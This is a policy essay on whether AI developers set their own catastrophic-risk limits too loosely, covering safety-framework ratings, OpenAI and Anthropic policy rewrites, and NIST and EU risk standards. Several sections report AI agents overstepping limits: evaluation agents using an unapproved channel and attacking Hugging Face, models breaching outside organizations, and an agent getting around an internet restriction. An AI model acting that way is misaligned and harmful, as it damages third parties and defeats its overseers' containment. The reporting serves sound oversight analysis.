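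This objection holds for ordinary harms but not for catastrophes. Damage to a company's reputation can exceed the harm it causes only while that harm is small compared with the company. Once a disaster would destroy the company, further harm adds nothing to its loss. The same developer may therefore be too cautious about embarrassing chatbot answers and too relaxed about a remote chance of mass death. Shavell mentions that a company that cannot pay might also take more care because money it spends on precautions cannot be lost in an accident, but he considers this effect unimportant. In the example, with a 2% probability of ruin, it amounts to a discount of about 2 cents on each dollar spent.

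The benefits to the public are a better argument. If a model would help researchers cure a common disease, the developer's profit could be a small fraction of the model's value, and a regulator that considered only the danger might block a release that would save lives. In the table above, the developer's limit would be right if the public benefit were $240 billion and too strict if it were larger.

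But a developer can often release a model later with better safeguards, instead of releasing it now or never. Suppose that in the original example a six-month delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, but cost the public $10 billion in benefits and the developer $5 billion in profit. The delay would prevent $50 billion in expected harm, far more than its total cost of $15 billion. The developer would still refuse to wait, because it would lose $5 billion in profit to avoid only $2 billion of its own expected losses. So although public benefits are a good reason not to ban useful models, they are a weak reason to leave the choice of safeguards entirely to the developer.

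### Is the dispute really about probabilities?

Many disagreements about AI risk have little to do with whose losses count. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe from a release at one in ten thousand will approve it whether they are deciding for the developer or for the public, and someone who puts it at 10% will oppose it in either case. In the example, the developer's incentives change the decision only if the probability lies between 0.6% and 5%. Askell and colleagues note that overconfidence can lead a company to invest too little in safety. This could happen even if the company cared about the public as much as about itself.

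This is the most serious objection, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of a catastrophe and the argument about incentives cannot provide one. The argument shows that a developer would accept too much risk under certain conditions, but it doesn't show that any actual release meets them. A critic who believes that current models carry almost no catastrophic risk can accept every premise and still see no urgent problem.

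Incentives do, however, affect how hard a developer tries to find out the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that the probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 4%, and that a thorough test would show which. The developer will release the model in either case, because both figures are below 5%, so the test cannot change its decision. For everyone together, the release is worth about $30 billion if the probability is 0.01% and costs $170 billion on average if it is 4%. Without the test, it would be better not to release the model. With the test, there is an even chance of learning that the release is safe enough. The test is therefore worth nearly $15 billion to everyone together, but a developer that would lose only its own worth in a catastrophe has no financial reason to pay for it.

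## What have developers done when they set their own limits?

Developers' conduct since 2024 tests the argument about incentives. If developers weigh mainly their own losses, they should keep their limits vague, relax them when a rival moves ahead, and spend too little on safeguards that mostly protect outsiders. If they also care about the public, they should sometimes give up time or money before anyone makes them. There are examples of both.

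### The promise made in Seoul

Leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). As the law firm Freshfields summarizes the terms, each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. In it, the company would state the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless it took countermeasures. The company would not develop or deploy a model if countermeasures could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

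This promise has the same gap as the clause in NIST's framework about stopping work when a risk is unacceptable. Each company sets its own threshold, so it also decides when its duty to stop begins.

The UK government reported that 27 nations at the same summit would develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI and agree on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. The companies wrote their own thresholds in the meantime.

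### Do companies state how much risk they accept?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Six other companies had promised a framework but had not published one. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had rated AI companies' risk management before. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every company on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with equal weight for each of the four parts.

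The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The scores for setting a risk tolerance were lower still. To earn full marks, a company had to say how much harm it would accept at what probability, for instance less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company did this. OpenAI came partway by defining severe harm as roughly thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But it didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept, and the developer and the public differed on that probability in the worked example above. OpenAI's definition is compatible with accepting either a 5% or a 0.6% chance.

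Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. It declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, saying its thresholds there were still exploratory. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies had a process for regulators or the public to help choose a risk tolerance. Eleven companies scored 0%, and Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and industry forums.

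Most companies use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a company requires extra safeguards, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Companies have a good reason to prefer capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is far easier than estimating the chance that someone will use it to kill thousands of people.

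That reason explains why companies cannot yet prove that they are below a numerical limit, but not why they haven't chosen one. A company can set a limit, such as a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of mass death, before it knows how to measure that chance, and outsiders could then at least argue about the figure. The defenders reply that nobody could check compliance with such a limit, so it would add a number to the document without changing any decision.

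The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a different method, in which a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it has a position in this debate, but it leaves the grading to the panel. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, and the Safety Frameworks area is closest to the subject here. The table shows its grades beside the percentages for the five companies that appear in both studies and have published frameworks.

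| Company | Whole framework, Stelling and colleagues | Risk tolerance only, Stelling and colleagues | Safety Frameworks grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | D |

The percentages for Anthropic describe a May 2025 policy that it has since replaced, while the panel judged the newer one. The two studies also use similar criteria, since the index divides its Safety Frameworks area into the same four parts. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used different criteria for a good framework.

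Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only what companies had put in writing, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. They also describe their benchmark as aspirational, because it borrows practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. Anthropic's score of 7% for risk tolerance therefore shows that a reader of its 2025 policy could not have worked out how large a risk the company was willing to run, but not that it was willing to run large ones.

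### Who accepts the remaining risk?

At all three leading companies, executives make the final decisions about risk. At OpenAI, the leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the leadership can also decide without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand information, and the full board can reverse them. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils to review such decisions, but the 2025 version replaced them with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute complains that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

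Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The trust can request an external review of a report and must approve the choice of reviewers. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

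Part of Anthropic's policy counts against the critics' premise that developers consider only their own gains and losses. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it says it aims for benefits that exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large". This is the calculation that gave the public's limit of 0.6% in the example. If Anthropic's executives carry it out faithfully, the company's limit will match the public's.

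But the people who make the estimate run a company that earns money from a favorable answer. They also have to put a value on benefits such as faster medical research, and optimism about those benefits can justify almost any risk. External reviewers are the main safeguard against this. Anthropic requires a full external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the company's research and leaves important information out of its public version.

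### Does the limit move when a competitor takes more risk?

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

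The condition about overall risk restricts OpenAI less than it seems to. Once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a second such model may add little to the total risk, because criminals can already use the first. So OpenAI can meet the condition more easily when a rival behaves worse. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met all the conditions.

Google DeepMind made a similar change later in 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, its new framework lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models, which the previous version did not allow. Meta's framework applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a capability already available elsewhere doesn't count.

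Anthropic's change was larger. Its original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a list of capability levels and the measures needed to keep each one's risk acceptable, backed by a commitment to pause. A clause in the 2025 version already let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, provided it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic (2026) then announced a complete rewrite on February 24.

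In the rewritten policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are strict, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on competitors, and the July version spells out when Anthropic promises to delay its work:

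- If it has a model that could automate AI research, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

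Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. Askell and colleagues expected companies to cut their spending on safety in that situation, which is the most likely one for now. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but doesn't promise one.

The company argues in its defense that the public cares about the total risk from all developers, and that a pause by one careful company might increase it. It says the least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This could be true, depending on how much the careful company reduces risk at the others. Suppose nine developers each run a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and a tenth, more careful one runs 0.5%. If the careful developer stops,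 the total yearly risk is about 8.6%. If it continues, the total is about 9.1%. Continuing is safer for the public only if the careful developer's research, example and lobbying reduce the risk at each of the other nine by at least about 6%, from 1% to roughly 0.94%.

A reduction of that size is possible, since a single good safety technique could spread through the industry. But nobody has measured the effect, and every developer has an interest in believing that its own presence makes the others safer. If all ten reasoned this way, none would stop. Anthropic has partly guarded against this by requiring its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any report in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

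Critics regard the rewrite as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned commitments including its promise not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. By his account, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute say that Anthropic's retreat undermined safety frameworks "across the board", and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, while other companies loosened their frameworks without saying why.

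The clearest example of an unexplained change comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A draft of its framework from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not claim to know why. The company may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen, but the sequence is what one would expect if the critics were right.

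### What happened when a model reached OpenAI's highest threshold?

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Stelling and colleagues credited the 2025 version with a commitment to halt further development at the Critical level. But a critic on a web forum noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

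In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. It limited the full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses requests for advanced cyberattacks.

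OpenAI may well have satisfied the purpose of its original rule, which was to keep a model with such abilities from reaching people who would misuse it. It held back some training during August while it strengthened its controls. But it revised the rule in the same weeks that the rule first applied to one of its products, and it alone decided that the new safeguards were good enough. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model met a fixed standard or OpenAI changed the standard to fit the model.

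In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show regulators how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but warned that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI considers intolerable therefore has to consult both.

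### When agents reached other people's systems

Starting in the summer of 2026, the public learned of several cases in which AI agents had got into someone else's computers during testing. The largest involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. They exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation would score them.

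At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organizations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

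| Incident | Who accepted the risk of the test | Whose systems the agents reached | When it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 11–13 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 |
| Breaches during faulty evaluations, from April | Anthropic | Three outside organizations | Anthropic made them public on July 30 |
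| Probing of government websites, summer | OpenAI | US government | OpenAI made it public in September |

These are the dates of public disclosure, and the developers may have told some victims earlier. Even so, Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. A developer cannot warn victims about an attack it hasn't noticed or include that attack in its risk estimate.

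The three cases support the claim that a developer's decisions can harm people who took no part in them. Hugging Face, for example, did not choose how securely OpenAI would isolate its agents. The cases are weaker evidence about motives. Anthropic set up its evaluations wrongly, but a company could make that mistake even if it had to pay for all the damage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what better containment would have cost or whether anyone had proposed it. Without that information, the cases can't show that either company spent too little on containment because outsiders would bear the loss.

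The incidents also don't test whether a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for. Each victim was an organization that could identify the attacker and seek compensation, and the damage reported so far is tiny compared with what these companies are worth. Ordinary liability and embarrassment should deter accidents of this size reasonably well. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the incidents, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests ended without trouble.

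They do bear on how far a developer's own risk estimate can be trusted. While testing its agents' ability to attack computers, OpenAI wrongly believed that they were isolated. The same kind of isolation would have to hold for a model that could do far more damage.

### Pauses, a shelved release and outside evaluators

Developers also paused some of their own training and testing in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After another incident on September 20, in which an agent got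 around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

These companies paused even though their rivals could use the time to catch up. The simplest version of the race does not predict this, because in the example with two developers, each did better by rushing whatever the other did, so neither should ever have stopped alone. But the pauses came after accidents that had already brought bad publicity and might bring lawsuits. A second breach in the same month would have been much more expensive than the first, so a company that cared only about its own losses might also have paused.

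The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model, due for public release in October, did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a product because of its own tests, before the model had hurt anyone. Commercial motives could have played a part here too, since an unreliable agent would also have annoyed customers, but a cautious regulator would have asked for roughly the same decision.

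Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, and released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, in June. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 under an export-control directive, citing national security. A public authority thus reached a stricter conclusion about a release that a relatively careful developer had already approved. However, export controls concern who gets access to a technology, and the order was not a ruling that the model's catastrophic risk was too high.

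In September, Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Such evaluators could see problems that a published report leaves out, and would make it harder for a company to deceive itself or others about a risk. But unless they can also block a release, the company still decides how much risk to accept.

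### The developers' request for a coordinated slowdown

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of these statements came with heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none said what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

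Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed to Meta's earlier delay of one of its own models over safety concerns as evidence that self-set limits can work. ETV Bharat reported his remarks in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

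Anthropic accepts the critics' premises about competition and cumulative risk in its own policy, which describes a collective action problem and states that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, not on any one of them. Anthropic also writes that the best way to put its industry recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. This implies that Anthropic does not trust every developer to choose its own risk tolerance.

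A developer's public support for a coordinated slowdown doesn't show whether it values the public's losses too little. A company that cared about outsiders as much as itself could still refuse to stop alone, for the reasons Anthropic gives. A company that cared only about itself could also ask for a coordinated slowdown. In the two-developer race, both companies did better when both were careful, so an enforceable agreement to be careful would make both richer.

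Two companies that cared only about their own losses could agree to be careful and still undervalue safeguards that mostly protect outsiders. With the figures used earlier, a safeguard that cut each company's risk from 1% to 0.5% would prevent $25 billion in expected harm per company but save each company only $1 billion in expected losses. If the safeguard cost each company $3 billion, they could agree not to buy it even with complete trust and perfect coordination.

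## Can a voluntary framework be made to count harm to society?

The mildest remedy would change only how organizations calculate risk, so that they count losses in full even when those losses fall on people outside the organization. The AI RMF would remain voluntary, and each organization would still choose its own risk tolerance. NIST received a proposal of this kind before it wrote the framework.

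### Adding society to the consequence term

In 2021, NIST asked the public what a framework for AI risk should contain. Seth Baum answered for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilization as a whole. He suggested a formula that people in engineering, public health and cybersecurity already use:

Risk = Probability × Consequence.

Under this formula, an unlikely event can rank as an important risk if its consequences are large enough. He also recommended that the consequence term "include consequences to society, not just consequences to the organization".

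Suppose a company runs an AI system that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion in harm. The company would bear $2 billion of this in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the other $98 billion. The company's risk register also lists two ordinary risks. All the figures are invented.

| Risk | Yearly probability | Loss to the company | Loss to everyone | Yearly risk, company's losses only | Yearly risk, everyone's losses |
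|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | 20% | $5 million | $8 million | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| Data breach | 5% | $30 million | $60 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Catastrophic accident | 0.01% | $2 billion | $100 billion | $200,000 | $10 million |

The accident is the smallest risk if the company counts only its own losses and the largest if it counts everyone's. The choice also affects which safeguards look worthwhile. A safeguard that cost $1 million a year and halved the chance of the accident would lose the company money, because it would reduce the company's expected losses by only $100,000 a year. It would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by $5 million a year.

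A company that adopted this proposal would need to keep both columns. Its directors and investors would still need to know what an accident would cost the company itself, and a single figure of $10 million would overstate that. The company would also need to count public benefits when deciding whether to release a system, or it would refuse some releases that were good for society overall. Baum's formula covers only harm, so it is better suited to ranking risks and choosing safeguards than to deciding on a release.

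Estimating the probability is the harder problem. Baum concedes that many AI developers will not be well equipped to estimate the probability or consequences of novel or rare events, for which little or no data exists. In the example, counting everyone's losses multiplies the accident's risk by 50. An analyst could cancel that increase by putting the probability at 1 in 500,000, which brings the full count back to $200,000, and nobody would have the evidence to prove the analyst wrong. The proposal therefore corrects how much weight the public's losses receive, but it can't stop a company from choosing a convenient probability.

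Baum's partial answer is that developers may be better at judging the specific factors that make a catastrophe more likely or more severe. He notes that experts may not yet agree on how much each factor matters, and suggests that NIST research the question.

### The impact scale NIST already had

NIST was already counting harm to outsiders in Special Publication 800-30, its 2012 guide to risk assessment for information security. Table H-3 of the guide rates the impact of an event from "very low" to "very high". An event rates "high" if an organization could expect it to have a severe or catastrophic effect on its own operations or assets, on individuals, on other organizations, or on the Nation. An event that severely harmed other people but not the organization would therefore still rate "high".

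People who commented on drafts of the AI RMF used this scale as a precedent. *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2022), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford, quotes the scale to show that NIST already took catastrophic effects into account elsewhere. It complains that the draft gave too little attention to catastrophic risks to society. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) makes a similar point. It shows that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers readers to a catalog of security controls, which refers them to SP 800-30. A company that follows the Cybersecurity Framework closely should therefore already be rating harm to the Nation.

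Both groups also worried that readers would misunderstand whose harm the AI RMF was about. The draft's harm categories included "harm to a system", with damage to the financial system as an example, and Schuett and Anderljung feared some organizations would read this as harm to the AI system itself. The UC Berkeley researchers asked NIST to reword a sentence about "risks to" software for the same reason.

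Schuett and Anderljung also proposed a change that bears directly on externalities. Under the draft, organizations would prioritize risks by their impact, likelihood, and the resources and methods available to address them. The two researchers wanted to add "optionality", or how far a person can choose not to be subject to an AI system's effects. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but someone who lives near a chemical plant run by AI would have to move away. Under their proposal, a company would give the plant's risk higher priority if the two were otherwise equal.

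The SP 800-30 scale is too coarse to measure catastrophe well. It gives four examples of a severe or catastrophic effect: the organization can no longer perform one of its primary functions, its assets suffer major damage, there is a major financial loss, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries. None of them describes harm to a whole society. An accident can rate "high" whether it kills one person or a million. An event with several severe or catastrophic effects rates "very high", so a factory fire that killed two workers and stopped production would probably qualify. A company that replaced the dollar figures in the table above with these ratings could give a bad outage and the $100 billion accident the same impact score. After accounting for the accident's low probability, it would probably rank the outage first again.

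### How Barrett and colleagues extended the scale

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, adapted the scale for AI. They were at UC Berkeley, and they wrote the guidance partly because they thought NIST might lack the resources to write its own detailed advice on catastrophe. They kept the five levels and changed "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole". Under the "high" level, they added a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

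- The same weakness could cause failures in several critical areas at once, such as infrastructure and essential services.
- Harms could build up or reinforce each other across society, for example if one biased model affected a large share of the population.
- The system could have many high-impact uses or misuses that its developer did not intend, as large language models do, or could help to improve the most advanced AI systems.
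- The system could do great damage by pursuing a badly specified goal, such as a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term aim.

This list partly solves the problem Baum identified. A developer that can't say whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 500,000 can still say whether hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on its model. Barrett and colleagues also tell organizations to record scenarios whose probability or consequences they cannot yet measure, especially if the impact could be severe, and to consider what might happen beyond the next year. Over ten years, the accident in the example has a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

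The factors are better at identifying dangerous kinds of system than at comparing individual systems. Nearly every frontier model has many possible high-impact misuses, so nearly all would rate "high" on impact. A developer could not tell from the rating whether its next model was ten times more dangerous than its last. Barrett and colleagues let organizations use numerical estimates with their own cutoffs instead, but this brings back the problem of making those estimates.

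Their argument for doing any of this appeals mainly to the company's own interests. They write that harm to society could also hurt the organization indirectly, through its reputation, sales and legal liabilities. This is a good reason for a company to look for such risks, and some companies will find dangers they had overlooked. But those indirect losses are the $2 billion in the example. A company that counts public harm only because it may hurt the company will still get the same $200,000 a year as before. To get $10 million, it needs some other reason to count the remaining $98 billion.

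### A threshold based on more than the organization's own tolerance

Counting everyone's losses doesn't settle how much risk is too much. The same group addressed this question in a guide for developers of general-purpose models, first published in 2023 and updated in January 2025. The updated version, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), goes through the AI RMF item by item and adds advice for the largest models. One item, Map 1.5, concerns the organization's own risk tolerance.

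For this item, Barrett and colleagues tell developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, in numbers, descriptions or both. The thresholds should at least rule out a substantial probability of severe or catastrophic outcomes that the developer has not adequately mitigated. Developers should base them on broadly recognized ideas of what is unacceptable for users, affected communities, society and the planet, as well as on their own risk tolerance. This is the main change from NIST's text, which lists people outside the organization as possible victims but does not give them a place in setting the tolerance.

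The guide draws on three sources for such broadly recognized ideas. The AI RMF advises stopping when catastrophic risks are present, and NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI has a similar passage about cases where "large-scale risks could occur". A code of conduct from the G7 countries says organizations should not develop or deploy advanced AI that poses substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. All three describe the kind of risk that is unacceptable, but none sets a probability, so a developer could accept or refuse the 1-in-10,000 accident under any of them.

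Barrett and colleagues also suggest a margin of safety, a gap between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, which safety engineers use in other fields. If a developer would accept a yearly risk of at most 1 in 10,000, and thought its estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, it would limit its estimated risk to 1 in 100,000. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and it would also make it harder to justify a risky release with an optimistic estimate, provided the developer set the margin before it knew which release it would block.

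In their one worked example, a developer should not develop or deploy an AI agent that can cause physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced deception, if there is a substantial chance that it won't correctly follow human intentions and nobody can adequately prevent or detect this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did something their operator had not intended, and the operator's controls failed to prevent it. But they broke into computers, which may not count as physical or psychological harm, so the developer could have argued that the example did not apply. However, Barrett and colleagues also list loss of control over an AI system and high-impact misuse, such as for cyber weapons, among the factors in severe harm, so a developer that wanted to apply the guide strictly would have had grounds to do so.

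The guide also covers harm that several companies could have prevented. Suppose criminals use a model, through another company's app, to shut down a port. The model's developer and the app's owner could each assume the harm belongs in the other's register. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organization take on the tasks for which it has substantially more information or ability than others in the chain. Tasks involving dangerous capabilities built into a model would usually fall to the model's developer.

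They want developers to review the high-priority steps, including the thresholds, when deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment. They also recommend that developers document which safeguards they considered and why they made their choices. A company could still decline the $1 million safeguard, but there would be a record that it knew the safeguard would prevent $5 million a year in expected harm.

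### The European draft standard

European officials have made the same criticism of existing standards, with more legal force behind it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for meeting these requirements. If the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements, a benefit known as the "presumption of conformity".

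*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, explains why international standards would not be enough. The JRC says these standards tend to protect the objectives of the organizations that use AI, while the AI Act is meant to protect individuals, and it sees "fundamental differences" between managing these two kinds of risk. It adds that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. The AI RMF therefore could not give one even if NIST rewrote its consequence term.

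The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, follows this advice about whose harm counts. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to the scope statement in *AI Risk Management*, the draft's entry at the German standards institute DIN. A provider that used only the left-hand risk column of the table above would be using the wrong method. The risks covered can also affect markets and "society at large", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

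Like the AI RMF, however, the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN. It does require providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. These criteria improve on NIST's "reasonable" tolerance because an inspector can check whether a provider has met them. But providers could still choose different criteria, just as developers can set different tolerances under the AI RMF. So even where the law requires risk management and the standard directs it at the public's safety, the provider makes the first decision about how much risk the public will bear.

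The draft would also miss many of the decisions that matter most for catastrophe. The JRC notes that the Commission's request for these standards leaves out the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. The standard could cover a hospital system built on such a model, but not a frontier developer's decision to train or release the model. The draft's focus on individuals is a smaller problem, since a catastrophe would harm many of them. Still, a provider could assess the danger to one patient at a time and never consider the total harm if every hospital's system failed on the same day.

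The standard was still unfinished in late 2026. The committee completed the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission for review, according to ETUC. The draft was open for comment in Finland from May 10 to July 9, 2026, according to *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), a notice from the Finnish standards body SFS. In Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), an edition in German and English, was open for comment from September 11 to November 11. The standards bodies do not appear to have announced a result. Approval is not guaranteed, since a related draft on quality management failed its vote in January after drawing 1,288 comments. The delay matters less now that the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

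### Has anyone changed their decisions?

There is little evidence that the voluntary guidance has changed what companies do. Barrett and colleagues tested their guide by applying it retrospectively to existing models, which can show that the advice is usable but not that anyone has adopted it. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it uses the guide to set its thresholds.

In the frontier safety frameworks described earlier, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already count harm to society in some form, but they have not said how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they stopped. A better consequence term would probably add little at these companies.

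A voluntary framework that counts harm to society could do more at organizations that have never thought of catastrophe as their own problem. A water utility that installs an AI control system may see a failure only as repair bills and angry customers, because its risk register has no place to record other harms. Adding a column for losses to everyone affected would cost almost nothing, and the utility might well act on what it found.

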